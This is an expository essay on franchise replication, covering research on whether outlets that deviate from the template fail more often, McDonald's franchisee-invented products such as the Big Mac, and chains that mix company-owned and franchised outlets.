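*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and colleagues, 2012) examined whether outlets that departed from the template were more likely to fail. The chain sold photocopying, office supplies and other services, mainly to small businesses and people working from home. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, presented at a conference in 2007 and described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*.

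*Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a more recent paper by Ringov, Asija, Joseph and colleagues, appears to study the same chain. The company began in 1980 and spent its first years working out its methods, which did not change between 1991 and 2000. New franchisees had two weeks of training, half of it practical work at an existing centre, so they learned from a template as well as from instruction.

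The chain owned no outlets. It divided the United States among 72 regional businesses, which sold new franchises and monitored existing ones in return for a share of the fees and royalties. The chain found its contracts hard to enforce in court. Its strongest threat was to refuse renewal, but contracts ran for ten years, so a new franchisee could ignore the rules for years with little to fear.

For the study of failure, the researchers used sales records from nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. Head office recommended a precise mix of 12 standard products and services. The most important was supposed to bring in 36 per cent of an outlet's sales and the least important 2 per cent. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales were from this mix. An outlet that took only 15 per cent of its sales from the most important product and made up the difference elsewhere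 would count as a poor copy. They also measured how much of each outlet's revenue came from products not on the list.

They then compared the outlets' chances of closing, allowing for size, past growth, changes of ownership and nearby competitors. An outlet one standard deviation (a measure of how widely outlets vary) further from the recommended mix was about twice as likely to fail. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one outlet in six is at least that much further from the mix than average. A similar increase in the share of revenue from nonstandard products was also associated with a doubled risk, whatever the rest of the mix. MIT Sloan Management Review describes both estimates as conservative.

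However, only 111 outlets closed, fewer than five in every 100. If the two papers describe the same outlets, the average one had been open for about five years, so the risk of closing was slightly under 1 per cent a year. At double that risk, about nine in 100 poor copies would close within five years, instead of four or five.

The published summary of Szulanski and Winter (2002), *Getting It Right the Second Time*, states that nearly all attempts at replication fail. That can't be true of this chain's new shops, though it may be true of companies trying to spread a practice between departments.

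Closure counts miss some failures, such as when a franchisee loses money for years and then cheaply sells a shop that stays open. The closed outlets had lasted 3.4 years on average and none had lasted more than seven, partly because of the length of the study. An outlet that opened after 1994 could not have been open for more than seven years when the records ended.

### Whether deviation causes failure

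MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that a change in what a shop sells can disrupt how it works. A shop that adds greeting cards has to choose them, display them and teach the staff about them. If the owner spends his mornings on cards, he may not notice that the best copier needs servicing.

But trouble can also come before deviation. Suppose a shop loses its biggest photocopying customer. Photocopying immediately makes up a smaller share of sales, so the shop deviates from the recommended mix although the owner has changed nothing. He then adds greeting cards to help pay the rent, and the shop closes a year later. The records show deviation followed by failure, but losing the customer caused both.

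The researchers dealt with part of this problem by controlling for past growth, which accounted for shops whose sales had already fallen. They could not account for an owner who tried new products because he knew his main customer was about to leave, or for one with debts that didn't appear in the sales records.

Differences in local demand are also hard to rule out. A shop beside a university may do a lot of binding, and one in a suburb may mostly post parcels. The researchers recognised this, and pointed out that outlets with an unusual mix also tended to sell products not on the list. This suggests that owners deliberately moved away from the template, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to. An owner with a poor location has the most reason to try something else, and his shop might have closed sooner if he hadn't.

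One remedy is to compare each outlet with itself at different times, as the research on termination laws did with states. *Reproducing Knowledge* cites such statistical methods. They work less well for closure, which can happen only once to an outlet. Closure always comes in the outlet's last month, so anything that rises or falls steadily over the years can look like a cause.

Head office taught the recommended mix because it had worked at the original shop and at others, so the mix partly describes what a healthy outlet looks like. A departure from it may therefore be a sign of trouble rather than the cause, and correcting it would not necessarily save the shop.

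Some deviation seems to come from weak supervision rather than local demand. Ringov and colleagues found that existing outlets dropped more of the required services when their regional supervisor was busy opening new ones, which is unlikely to have changed what customers needed. The effect was small. In the main estimate, each extra opening in a month was associated with at most one more missing service for every 20 existing outlets. They also cite Knott (2001), who found that outlets followed the routines less closely after they left a franchise and nobody monitored them.

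A field consultant can use the result without knowing which explanation is right. An outlet drifting away from the mix is more likely than most to be in trouble, so it makes sense to visit it early. Ordering the owner to return to the mix is harder to justify, because that helps only if the deviation is causing the trouble.

### Survival, sales and profit

The researchers had no figures for the outlets' costs, so they could not say whether exact copies were more profitable. Survival is an imperfect substitute for profit. Suppose 100 franchisees follow the mix and earn $50,000 a year each, and five of their shops close within five years. Another 100 add a service of their own and earn $60,000 each, but nine of their shops close in the same period. Many people would still prefer to be in the second group, even though its failure rate is nearly twice as high.

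By then, Ringov and colleagues counted 13 required products and services, and the average outlet lacked about one. They estimate that outlets without the full set sold 5.53 per cent less. Average sales were about $30,000 a month, so the difference is roughly $1,650 a month.

This is a clear loss for the franchisor but may not be for the franchisee. If he stops renting out mailboxes, he loses the rent, but he can use the wall for something else and no longer pays anyone to sort the letters. His profit could rise even as his sales fall. This is another case of the old conflict over basing royalties on sales, and it gives a franchisor a reason to insist on the full range of services even where an outlet would be more profitable without some of them.

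An outlet that doesn't offer a service may still hurt the rest of the chain. A customer who rents a mailbox in Denver may expect the same service in Phoenix, and the chain had national agreements with suppliers and large customers that depended on every outlet offering the same things. That harm would not show up in the outlet's own sales or in whether it closed.

### Copying first and adapting later

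Differences between places should matter more across borders than within the United States. Szulanski and Jensen (2008), in *Growing through copying*, tested exact copying in 23 countries. They studied master licensees, who buy the right to build a franchise network in a country, and measured how closely each followed the franchisor's plan for building it. Licensees who copied the plan more exactly in the first year had faster-growing networks for several years afterwards.

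The company was Mail Boxes Etc., according to *When innovation hurts* (2009), a press release from Brigham Young University, where Jensen taught. The company gave each licensee a 52-week plan with 335 steps. A licensee who followed 10 per cent more of the plan, about 33 extra steps, had 20 more shops after eight years.

Jensen told BYU that every step was there for a reason, but that nobody knew for sure which ones were important. To find out, the company could ask each new licensee to leave out a different step, but it would need 335 countries to test every step once. Some steps may matter only in combination, and there are nearly 56,000 possible pairs, so it is easier to follow them all.

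The Austrian licensee thought his market was too different for the American plan. He looked for more educated franchisees, hoping they would innovate, but they expected a higher return than the business could give them. He had fewer candidates, and the network grew slowly. The Canadian licensee also doubted the plan but copied it exactly for four years, and began to adapt it only when he thought he understood why it worked. By 2009 Canada had the company's second-largest network.

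These two cases illustrate the argument well but don't prove it. Canada is much more like the United States than Austria is, so copying was likely to work better there. The count of steps is also ambiguous, because a licensee who never got round to a step and one who replaced it with something better would both count as poor copiers. The average licensee followed only about half the plan, and some may have skipped steps because they were short of money or badly organised.

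BYU also reports that a licensee who followed the whole plan would have had 163 more shops than the average licensee. At 20 shops for each tenth of the plan, the half that the average licensee didn't follow would add only about 100. The higher figure presumably comes from a model in which later steps add more shops than earlier ones. If hardly anyone completed the plan, that figure depends more on the model's assumptions than on results from any country.

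The plan was a written document, so the study is better evidence for following detailed instructions than for preferring a template to a manual. The American chain in the study of closures may also have been Mail Boxes Etc., as its services and founding date suggest. If so, much of the evidence for exact copying comes from one company with an unusually well-tested business.

Jensen and Szulanski (2004) found similar evidence in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers*. Adapting a practice to a new country made it harder to transfer, although they had expected the opposite.

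One reason may be that an exact copy makes mistakes easier to trace. If a new shop differs from the template in 10 ways and is also in a new country, its owner has 11 possible explanations for poor results. If he has changed nothing, he can start with the country. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge about a German chemical company that copied its processes exactly at a new plant in Thailand and still ran into problems. Because everything else was the same, the company soon traced them to the local water.

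Szulanski recommends exact copying only at first. He says Starbucks began as an imitation of an Italian coffee bar, with opera music, no seats and no skimmed milk, and then changed whatever made no sense in America. In the study of 23 countries, the advantage of exact copying disappeared after eight years, and adapting to local markets then became more important.

### Core and peripheral elements

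The usual case for earlier adaptation is that only some parts of a franchise need to be the same everywhere. Kaufmann and Eroglu (1999), in *Standardization and Adaptation in Business Format Franchising*, argue that a franchisor has to balance the savings from uniformity against the benefits of suiting local markets. Cox and Mason, in *Geographical Pressures To Deviate From Franchise Formats*, set out their scheme, which divides a franchise into four components. Each has core elements, which the franchisor must enforce without exception because the system could not survive without them, and peripheral elements, which it can allow to vary. For a pizza chain, the division might look like this:

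| Component | What it covers | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product or service deliverables | What the chain sells | The dough and toppings | Extra pizzas and side dishes |
| Benefit communicators | Signs of a quality that customers can't check directly | Clean uniforms | Customer comment cards |
| System identifiers | Whatever marks the shop as part of the chain | The trade name | The colour scheme |
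| Format facilitators | Equipment and procedures behind the scenes | Sales reports for calculating the royalty | How the franchisee recruits staff |

Cox and Mason interviewed 40 franchisors in the United Kingdom, most of them well established, and found a similar pattern. None allowed franchisees to change core elements, but many let them vary prices, local advertising, recruitment or part of the product range. At one pizza delivery chain, franchisees had to buy the dough and toppings from the franchisor but could add pizzas to suit local customers, such as pizzas with halal meat. Every outlet had a different menu. A Domino's franchisee in Glasgow set local prices and added local flavours and Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. He became one of the chain's most successful franchisees and won a local award in 2001.

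These examples show that a chain can allow some variety and still prosper, but they don't show how often local changes fail, because franchisees whose local flavours didn't sell would not have won awards. Cox and Mason also warn that franchisors may not know about all the changes their franchisees make, or may not want to admit that they have lost control. The finding that no franchisor allowed changes to the core is partly a matter of definition, because a franchisor is unlikely to call something core after letting franchisees change it.

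The scheme requires the franchisor to know which elements are essential, and Winter and Szulanski argue that it often doesn't. The owner of the print shop would have listed the position of the copiers as peripheral. A chain that wrongly treats an element as essential will enforce a useless or even harmful rule for years, because exact copies reproduce the template's mistakes as well as its strengths.

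Experience reduces this problem. Of the 40 franchisors that Cox and Mason interviewed, 16 had changed core elements in their early years, which suggests that they did not know at first what their core was. This fits Winter and Szulanski's two phases. A franchisee therefore has better reason to copy closely in an established chain than in a new one, where the tenth franchisee may still be copying guesses.

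Even a well-tested template can be wrong for a very different market. Cox and Mason mention a Mexican franchisor that expanded into the United States and failed, reportedly because it ignored American tastes. In *Redesigning routines for replication*, Gupta, Hoopes and Knott argue that a company may have to redesign a routine before introducing it in a completely new setting. Redesigning is also difficult, and the redesign they studied failed.

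## Products invented by franchisees

Franchisees invented three of McDonald's best-known products, the Filet-O-Fish, the Big Mac and the Egg McMuffin. Head office had doubts about all three and adopted them after the franchisees had made and sold them. On average, though, outlets that depart from a chain's formula are more likely to close.

### The Filet-O-Fish

Lou Groen opened the first McDonald's in the Cincinnati area in January 1959 and took $307.38 on the first day. About 87 per cent of the local population was Catholic, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Fishy History of the McDonald’s Filet-O-Fish Sandwich*. Catholics then did not eat meat on Fridays, and Groen's Friday takings were only about $75. His customers were going to Frisch's, a nearby Big Boy restaurant that sold a halibut sandwich.

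Groen took the idea of a fish sandwich to head office in 1961. Ray Kroc told him he didn't want his stores "stunk up with the smell of fish". Executives also worried that fish was more complicated to cook, according to McDonald's (2016). According to a company history quoted in Tenkotte's *Cincinnati's Lou Groen, a 'Big Fish' in McDonald's restaurants nationwide*, Groen then collected figures on competitors' fish sales, estimated how much business he was losing and worked out what it would cost to add fish. Then he flew to Chicago with a slide show about how a McDonald's kitchen could make the sandwich, and cooked one for the managers.

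Kroc had his own idea for a meatless sandwich, the Hula Burger, made of grilled pineapple and cheese on a bun. He agreed to sell both on Good Friday 1962 and keep whichever sold more. He also bet Fred Turner a new suit that the pineapple would win. The fish sandwich outsold it 350 to 6.

The contest probably mattered less than it does in the story. Groen's sales ledger records his first fish sandwich on 13 February 1962, two months before Good Friday, and 2,324 sales in the first month. If the contest took place in his restaurants, his regular customers already knew the fish. Crux's *Origins of the Filet-O-Fish created to serve a local Catholic community* (2025) gives 2,324 as the first month's sales after the sandwich went to the whole chain in 1963. But the chain already had 345 restaurants in the spring of 1962, so this figure would mean fewer than seven sandwiches per restaurant.

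Groen's Friday sales rose from $100 to as much as $500, and his restaurant's total sales grew by 30 per cent within two years. If he took about $300 on each of the other six days, an extra $400 on Fridays would have raised his weekly sales by 21 per cent. The rest of the growth must then have come from other days, which fits the claim in the company history that the fish also helped to sell hamburgers during the week. A young restaurant in a growing chain might have gained some of those sales anyway.

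Demand turned out to extend far beyond Groen's neighbourhood. In 2015 McDonald's sold a quarter of its Filet-O-Fish sandwiches during Lent, which lasts about an eighth of the year. The sandwich therefore sells a little more than twice as fast in Lent as at other times, but most people buy it for reasons other than Lent.

### The Big Mac

Jim Delligatti owned about a dozen McDonald's restaurants around Pittsburgh by the mid-1960s and was struggling to compete with Big Boy and Burger King. He had once managed a Big Boy in California and remembered its double hamburger with special sauce. According to Taipei Times (2016), executives feared that adding the Big Mac would slow the kitchens and that its higher price would deter customers. The basic hamburger cost 18 cents, and the Big Mac would cost 45 cents.

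Ralph Lanphar, a regional manager in Ohio, lobbied for Delligatti, and head office let him test the burger in one town, Uniontown, on condition that he used only McDonald's ingredients. The two patties did not fit on the standard bun, so Delligatti broke the test's main condition by ordering a larger sesame-seed bun from a local baker. He cut it in three and began selling the Big Mac on 22 April 1967.

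Sales rose by 12 per cent, according to DW's *Creator of the McDonald's Big Mac dies*, and Delligatti began selling the burger in his other restaurants. McDonald's added it to the national menu in 1968, and a year later it accounted for 19 per cent of the company's sales. Much of that was probably not new business, since a customer who would otherwise have bought two hamburgers for 36 cents spent only nine cents more on a Big Mac. The 12 per cent rise is a better guide to what the burger added, though it may include people who came only once because of the newspaper advertisements.

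### The Egg McMuffin

Herb Peterson, who had three restaurants in the Santa Barbara area, wanted to sell breakfast. McDonald's restaurants traditionally opened at 11, so Peterson was paying for a kitchen that stood idle all morning. In 1971 he tried to turn eggs Benedict into something people could eat with their hands. He found packaged hollandaise sauce disappointing and used a slice of cheese instead. A blacksmith made him a Teflon-coated ring to give the egg the same shape as the muffin.

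Peterson tested the sandwich locally for six months before he showed it to Kroc, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Egg McMuffin Creator Dies*. Another article in the same paper reports that the unauthorised item annoyed head office. Peterson seems to have expected trouble from Kroc too. The Daily Meal's *Why McDonald's Egg McMuffin Almost Didn't Get The Green Light* quotes Kroc's memoir, in which he wrote that he might have rejected the sandwich out of hand "because it was a crazy idea". But Peterson's son told KCLU (2025) that Kroc ate four of them. Two months later Peterson cooked for the board in Chicago, bringing his egg ring and a chef's costume.

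McDonald's put the sandwich into test markets in 1972, finished introducing it across the United States in 1975 and added a full breakfast menu in 1977. Peterson's son says breakfast is now 35 per cent of the business. A few other franchisees had started to think about a breakfast menu in 1970, according to the company's *A brief and delicious history of the Egg McMuffin* (2020), so McDonald's might well have sold breakfast without Peterson, though perhaps with a different sandwich.

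### How an exception becomes a standard

The three products went through much the same steps before every restaurant sold them:

| Step | Filet-O-Fish | Big Mac | Egg McMuffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Head office refused, then allowed a test | Head office allowed a test, but Delligatti broke its condition on ingredients | Peterson tested it before showing it to Kroc |
| First local trial | February 1962 | April 1967 | 1971 |
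| Trial elsewhere | Selected restaurants, Good Friday 1962 | Delligatti's other restaurants | Test markets, 1972 |
| Change to suit every kitchen | Cod replaced halibut | A larger bun became standard | The ring gave every egg the same shape |
| On the menu nationwide | By 1965 | 1968 | 1975 |

A local trial can show that people will buy a product from its inventor, but the inventor has designed it for his own customers and badly wants it to succeed. The Good Friday contest showed that customers preferred fish to pineapple on a day when many of them avoided meat, but not how fish would sell in a mostly Protestant town in July. To find out whether a product will sell elsewhere, a chain should try it in restaurants whose managers have no stake in the idea, including some that the chain owns. McDonald's came closest to this with the Egg McMuffin.

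Next, the chain has to adapt the product so an ordinary crew can make it from ingredients the chain can buy everywhere. According to Business Insider, the food technologist Al Bernardin worked on the fish's cooking time, breading and thickness. Kroc added half a slice of cheese after one of Groen's young employees tried it. The egg ring worked like the scoop for french fries, letting a cook produce the right shape without special skill.

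It was sensible for head office to require Delligatti to use only McDonald's ingredients, because every restaurant could already get them. When McDonald's adopted the Big Mac, it had to supply a new bun to the whole chain.

Changing an ingredient is easier if the kitchen can handle the new one in the same way. According to *Filet O Fish*, an encyclopedia-style article, a customer in Wellington, New Zealand, told a McDonald's manager that he could make a better-tasting fish fillet. The manager gave him a box of fillets and asked for identical ones that tasted better, which presumably meant the crew wouldn't have to learn anything new. He made them from red cod and supplied that restaurant and later several others in the country.

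Once a procedure is in the manual, its inventor has to follow it too. Groen kept using halibut until other restaurants got the sandwich in 1963, when McDonald's made him switch to the cheaper cod, according to Today I Found Out's *The Surprisingly Interesting Story Behind the Filet-O-Fish Sandwich*. Keeping his original recipe would have meant breaking the rules again. His family remembers him saying that the halibut was better.

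Franchisees still contribute products this way. In 2016 McDonald's introduced a larger and a smaller Big Mac, and Entrepreneur traces both ideas to franchised restaurants in Ohio and Texas.

### Learning within and between owners

Most of what an outlet learns is less conspicuous than a new sandwich. A crew may find a quicker way to stretch dough or waste less cheese, but nobody will travel to headquarters to demonstrate it. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, looked for this sort of learning in 36 pizza shops in south-western Pennsylvania. The shops belonged to ten franchisees of the same corporation.

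The researchers followed the shops week by week for a year and a half. As a shop made more pizzas, the cost of each one fell significantly. Shops also benefited from the experience of other shops with the same owner, but not from that of shops with different owners, even though all the shops belonged to the same chain.

An owner with several shops can tell all his managers about a better method or move an experienced worker from one shop to another. He also keeps the savings from every shop that adopts the method. Neighbouring franchisees have fewer reasons to talk and may compete for the same customers. Delligatti could put the Big Mac into a dozen restaurants without persuading another owner, but he needed Lanphar to make his case to head office. A field consultant who visits many owners' outlets can also carry smaller improvements between them, if he notices them.

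Even within one owner's business, knowledge may not travel far. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience* examined which pizza restaurants in Texas survived. Restaurants benefited from their owner's local experience but not from the owner's experience in distant places. The same was true of the franchisor's experience, although the researchers had expected its distant experience to help because franchisors usually write down what they learn. Many lessons may be about local suppliers, traffic and competitors, which would make a product that sells everywhere an unusual kind of local discovery.

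Darr, Argote and Epple also found that the Pennsylvania shops quickly lost what they had learned. They suggested staff turnover as a possible cause but could not confirm it from their data, according to López and Suñé in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*.

López and Suñé found clearer evidence in a factory, where they recorded who cut salted cod on one production line in each of 225 shifts. The equipment, supervisors and products hardly changed, but the company brought in temporary workers when demand was high. Productivity fell when inexperienced workers joined, partly because they were cautious around a fast-moving saw. The evidence comes from one line in one factory, and sawing frozen or salted fish is not much like making pizza, but it makes staff turnover a more plausible explanation for what happened in the pizza shops.

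The pizza shops presumably already had a manual, so most of the knowledge they lost must have been missing from it or something workers could learn only through practice.

### Ideas that head office turned down

Many chains have a formal way for franchisees to suggest improvements. Friesl and Larty, in *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies*, studied what happened when this failed at a chain they call Alpha, which sold marketing products and related services to businesses in the United Kingdom and Ireland. It had more than 50 outlets. Franchisees could raise ideas in private meetings with the managing director and at quarterly meetings of the whole chain. The researchers interviewed 20 franchisees and several people at head office, and described four ideas that the managing director at first rejected:

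| Idea | His objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training courses for senior managers | Alpha did not know this market | Four franchisees developed and sold courses without approval |
| A website with more functions for customers | Alpha sold face to face | Head office paid for a website where customers could manage their accounts |
| Sending after-sales information by email | A printed pack set Alpha apart | Many franchisees emailed it without telling him |
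| A new product sold online | Online sales did not fit Alpha's methods | A franchisee dropped the online part, and Alpha adopted the product |

In the two cases that head office accepted, franchisees backed their requests with evidence. One group pressed for the website for about a year and a half. They asked customers what they wanted and learned that they cared more about tracking their purchases than about buying online. This answered the managing director's objection, since Alpha would still sell face to face. The franchisee with the new product researched it for six months, rented space for it and ran a pilot at his own expense. Groen had done much the same when he brought his figures and slides to Chicago.

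The training courses failed to spread for a different reason. Once the courses were selling, the managing director changed his mind and wanted to offer them throughout the chain. The franchisees, who had spent a year developing them, asked for payment. Head office refused, so the franchisees kept sharing the courses among themselves and selling them in their own regions.

Their reluctance is a kind of free riding in reverse, because the inventor pays for an improvement that mostly benefits others. Suppose a new course costs £30,000 to develop and adds £5,000 a year to profits at each of 50 outlets. The chain recovers the cost in about six weeks, but a franchisee with one outlet takes six years. A franchisee with a dozen outlets takes six months, which may be one reason Delligatti could afford to experiment. Alpha could have solved the problem by paying for the courses.

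Earlier researchers usually explained departures from a chain's methods as misguided adaptation to local conditions or as gradual drift. Friesl and Larty add that a departure can be a side effect of trying to improve the system for everyone. The franchisees first took their ideas to head office, and developed their own versions when it refused. Because they shared these versions with one another, several outlets departed from the standard in the same way at the same time. A field consultant who finds ten outlets breaking the same rule in the same way should ask whether the rule is wrong, even though this might look like ordinary disobedience.

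The printed pack is harder to judge than it may appear. Emailing it was cheaper and quicker for franchisees, and one of them said it contained the same information. The managing director believed that customers valued a printed folder, but franchisees would save money by emailing the pack even if he was right. Alpha could have settled the argument by sending half its customers the printed version, emailing the rest, and comparing later sales.

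### The failures nobody counted

Groen, Delligatti and Peterson, like the award-winning Domino's franchisee in Glasgow, are remembered because their ideas worked, so their stories are no evidence of how often local ideas fail.

Nobody seems to have counted the franchisees' products that failed at McDonald's. The chain had 345 restaurants in the spring of 1962, and Peterson's first restaurant was the 1,103rd. If the chain averaged 700 restaurants over the ten years from Groen's sandwich to Peterson's, and one in ten tried a new product each year, there would have been about 700 trials. Three great successes would then be fewer than one in 200. The true number of trials could easily have been much higher or lower.

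The Alpha cases do not give a success rate either. Head office adopted two of the four ideas, but Friesl and Larty had deliberately looked for ideas that met resistance. They started with eight cases and dropped four, three because there was too little information and one because it closely resembled a case they kept. The study does not include ideas that the managing director liked at once or ideas that franchisees gave up after the first refusal.

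Johnson's teaching case for Vanderbilt University lists pizza, veggie burgers, popcorn and pasta as flops at McDonald's, though it doesn't say who proposed them. At least one bad idea, the Hula Burger, came from Kroc at head office. The case also says that the many additions to the menu helped to narrow McDonald's lead over Burger King in speed. The executives who worried that the Big Mac would slow down the kitchens were wrong to expect it to fail, but right that adding products could slow service.

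Some chains try to catch failures before outlets start selling a new product. An executive at one pizza chain told Pizza Marketplace that the chain first showed new products to an advisory committee. The committee predicted that an enchilada pizza would not work in the Deep South, and customers there did respond differently from those in Texas. Testing the pizza only in Texas could have led to an expensive mistake.

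The successful McDonald's products had better evidence behind them than many local ideas do. Groen and Delligatti each copied a product that Big Boy was already selling, so they knew people would buy it. They still had to find out whether a McDonald's kitchen could make it quickly and cheaply.

Trying new products can be worthwhile for a chain even if few succeed. If each of 700 trials lost $1,000, the total loss would be $700,000. One product that added $1,000 a year to profits at each of 1,000 restaurants would recover that in less than nine months. But the franchisees whose ideas failed would bear the losses, while most of the gain would go to people who had tried nothing. Departing from the formula can therefore be a bad bet for the average franchisee even though it occasionally produces something very valuable for the chain.

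The chain gets this benefit only if it finds out what its franchisees have tried. Head office knew where and when Delligatti's test began, and could look at the sales. When Alpha's franchisees secretly emailed their after-sales packs, the managing director could not compare their results with those of outlets that still used paper, and if the emails had been driving customers away, he would not have known why.

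## Chains that mix company-owned and franchised outlets

A head office that doubts a franchisee's idea can try it in a company-owned outlet, if it has one. Many chains run some outlets themselves and franchise others, and researchers call such a chain a plural form. *Optimisation de la pluralité statutaire des réseaux de franchise* (Cliquet and Pénard, 2002) classified 355 French franchise networks and found that in about half of them, franchisees and the company each ran at least 15 per cent of the outlets. The management scholar Jeffrey Bradach argued that the two kinds of outlet make up for each other's weaknesses.

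### Bradach's restaurant chains

Bradach studied five American restaurant chains, including KFC, Pizza Hut, Hardee's and Jack in the Box, and published the results in a 1997 article and a 1998 book, *Franchise Organizations*. He interviewed people in the chains and organised his findings around four things a chain has to do: add outlets, keep them uniform, respond to local conditions and sometimes change the whole system.

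These tasks can conflict. A restaurant in a fishing port might sell a lot of crab, but adding it to the menu would make the restaurant less like the others. Company outlets help most with uniformity, because head office can tell its own managers what to do. Franchisees bring money for new outlets and have good reason to notice what local customers want. To change the whole system, a chain needs ideas, an honest test of them and a way to get every outlet to adopt the good ones. Bradach thought a mixed chain was better at this than a chain with only one kind of outlet.

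Spranger began the research in *Plural Franchise Organizations* (2005) because he found Bradach's study too anecdotal and too dependent on five cases. He also pointed out that the sandwich chain Subway was growing fast with no company outlets. Bradach's interviews are good evidence of how people in a mixed chain deal with each other, but they can't show that such a chain does better than a fully franchised one like Subway.

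### Directing managers and persuading franchisees

*Monitoring Policy and Organizational Forms in Franchised Chains* (Pénard, Raynaud and Saussier, 2010) reports that managers of company outlets in Bradach's study earned mainly a fixed salary. Some also got a small bonus, which depended largely on meeting standards of uniformity rather than on financial results. The main reward for a good manager was promotion. These managers have good reason to install a new menu board on the day head office asks for it, even if it doesn't increase sales.

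Head office knew much less about its franchised outlets than about the ones it owned. The only financial figure they sent was monthly revenue, which it used to calculate the royalty. One executive told Bradach, "The worst thing you can do is treat a franchisee like an employee." Head office could not promote a franchisee, and usually had to convince him that a change would make him money.

The contract still gives the franchisor a good deal of power, and franchisees know this when a field consultant tries to persuade them. But McDonald's needed years of litigation to remove Raymond Dayan, its franchisee in Paris, so even a franchisor with a strong contract has reason to try persuasion first.

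A survey of the largest German franchise system, a chain of travel agencies, partly supports the executive's advice. *How Does the Franchisor's Choice of Different Control Mechanisms Affect Franchisees' ...* asked 187 employed managers and 147 franchisees almost identical questions. Managers were more satisfied when head office controlled how they did their work, but this made no difference to franchisees' satisfaction. Both groups were more satisfied when head office judged them by results, although the researchers had expected managers to dislike it.

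The franchisees did not seem to resent close control, but they did not value it either. Fewer than a third of those invited answered the survey, though, and franchisees who were angry with head office may have ignored it because head office was promoting it.

Some chains combine the two arrangements in a single outlet. At the French hotel chain Campanile, many franchisees were mainly investors, and the company supplied its own staff to run the hotel. Cliquet and Pénard report that Bradach compared such blends to the sirens of mythology, because they appear to offer the best of both forms but weaken what is distinctive about each. An investor who leaves the hotel to the company's staff can't contribute much local initiative. The company has more control over the staff, but it has to supervise them as it would in its own hotels.

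### How each side checks the other

Company outlets let a chain try out a change before it asks franchisees to pay for it. They also provide evidence for sceptical franchisees. If one says that a new oven will slow his kitchen down, the field consultant can take him to a company restaurant that has used one for six months.

A test in a company-owned restaurant may not show that a change is profitable for a franchisee. Suppose a new oven costs $20,000 a year and raises sales by $100,000, of which $30,000 remains after food and wages. The company restaurant gains $10,000. A franchisee who pays 14 per cent of sales in rent and royalties would owe another $14,000 and lose $4,000, so he could reject the oven even if he believed every figure from the test.

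Franchisees in turn can tell head office things its employees may keep to themselves. A manager who hopes for promotion may not want to say his boss's new sandwich is a mistake. A franchisee has his own money at stake and is harder to remove, so he can speak more freely.

Franchisees also contribute ideas, as they did with the Big Mac. Most of the 40 British franchisors that Cox and Mason interviewed regarded franchisees as an important source of innovation, but only a minority had introduced franchisees' ideas throughout the chain. The economist Shira Lewin-Solomons argues in *The Plural Form in Franchising* that a chain needs enough company outlets to have a proper incentive to judge such ideas well. A head office that runs no restaurants collects royalties on the extra sales an idea brings but doesn't pay the extra costs.

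A chain with both kinds of outlet can also compare their results. If a company restaurant keeps its food costs at 28 per cent of sales, a nearby franchisee who spends 33 per cent will want to know how. A company manager whose restaurant is slower than a franchisee's across town may have to explain why to his boss. Both have a reason to improve without being ordered to. But such comparisons are difficult if franchisees report only their sales.

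Finally, some managers leave the company to become franchisees. They already know the standards, and head office has watched them work for years, so it is less likely to choose badly. The prospect of owning a restaurant may also encourage managers to work hard even though their salary is fixed. However, a chain that recruited only its own managers would get fewer outside ideas like the one Jim Delligatti brought from Big Boy.

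*The plural form from the inside* reports on interviews with 38 franchisees in mixed networks. They generally thought company outlets helped the network develop and made it easier to manage, but they also saw problems with the network's culture and cohesion, and potential for conflict and extra costs.

### Which outlets perform better

Directly comparing company-owned and franchised outlets can be misleading because they are often in different places. Chabaud, Lavit d'Hautefort and Saussier, in *The Rational of Plural Forms*, examined 150 outlets of one French chain. The company-owned outlets at first appeared to do better, both financially and in quality, but once the researchers allowed for each outlet's characteristics, the franchised ones did better.

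For example, suppose a company outlet earns $100,000 at a good site and $50,000 at a poor one, and a franchisee would earn $10,000 more at either. If the company has put 80 per cent of its own outlets but only 20 per cent of franchised outlets on good sites, its outlets average $90,000 and the franchised ones $70,000. The company appears to be the better operator, although it earns less than a franchisee would at every site.

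The French study also found that company outlets responded faster to changes imposed by head office, and that this led to higher quality. This fits well with Bradach's account, since a franchisee may run his shop better from day to day but be slower to adopt a new way of running it. The study covers only one chain, though, and corrects only for the site differences that the researchers could measure.

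Lewin-Solomons asked staff at five American chains whether company-owned or franchised outlets were more efficient. Staff at two chains said franchised outlets were. Staff at the third said only that franchisees' profits varied more, staff at the fourth gave mixed answers, and the fifth had no company-owned outlets to compare. Almost all franchisees said that franchisees were more efficient.

According to *Decision Structures in Franchise Systems of the Plural Form* (Kranz and Lewin-Solomons, 2008), Sorenson and Sørensen (2001) argued that company-owned and franchised outlets play different roles in exploring new methods and in what the organisation learns. Managers of company-owned outlets have incentives to maintain established practices, while franchisees have more reason to look for new ones. If this is right, a chain with outlets in many different kinds of town should gain more from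 franchisees than one whose markets are all alike.

Spranger compared franchisors' profits and found that they were highest in chains with both franchised and company-owned outlets. This is weaker evidence for the plural form than it seems, because a franchisor keeps all the profit of an outlet it owns and only a royalty from the others, so owning some outlets will usually raise its profit. The franchisor also has to invest in the outlets it owns, and its accounts don't include the franchisees' profits.

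### Company outlets as a restraint on head office

Kranz and Lewin-Solomons argue that a franchisor may own outlets partly to reassure franchisees about how it will behave. A franchisor that has to make every change in its own outlets too bears some of the cost, so it has less reason to order changes that raise sales by less than they cost.

Their model makes it possible to work out how large a cost the franchisor would accept. Let γ be the share of outlets that it owns and ρ the royalty rate. For the last part of any change that it orders, such as the final hour of longer opening, it is willing to let each outlet spend

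1 + ρ(1 − γ)/γ

dollars for every extra dollar of sales. For the chain as a whole, anything above $1 is a waste. With a royalty of 5 per cent, the figures are:

| Share of outlets the company owns | Cost it would accept for an extra dollar of sales |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5.95 |
| 5% | $1.95 |
| 15% | $1.28 |
| 50% | $1.05 |

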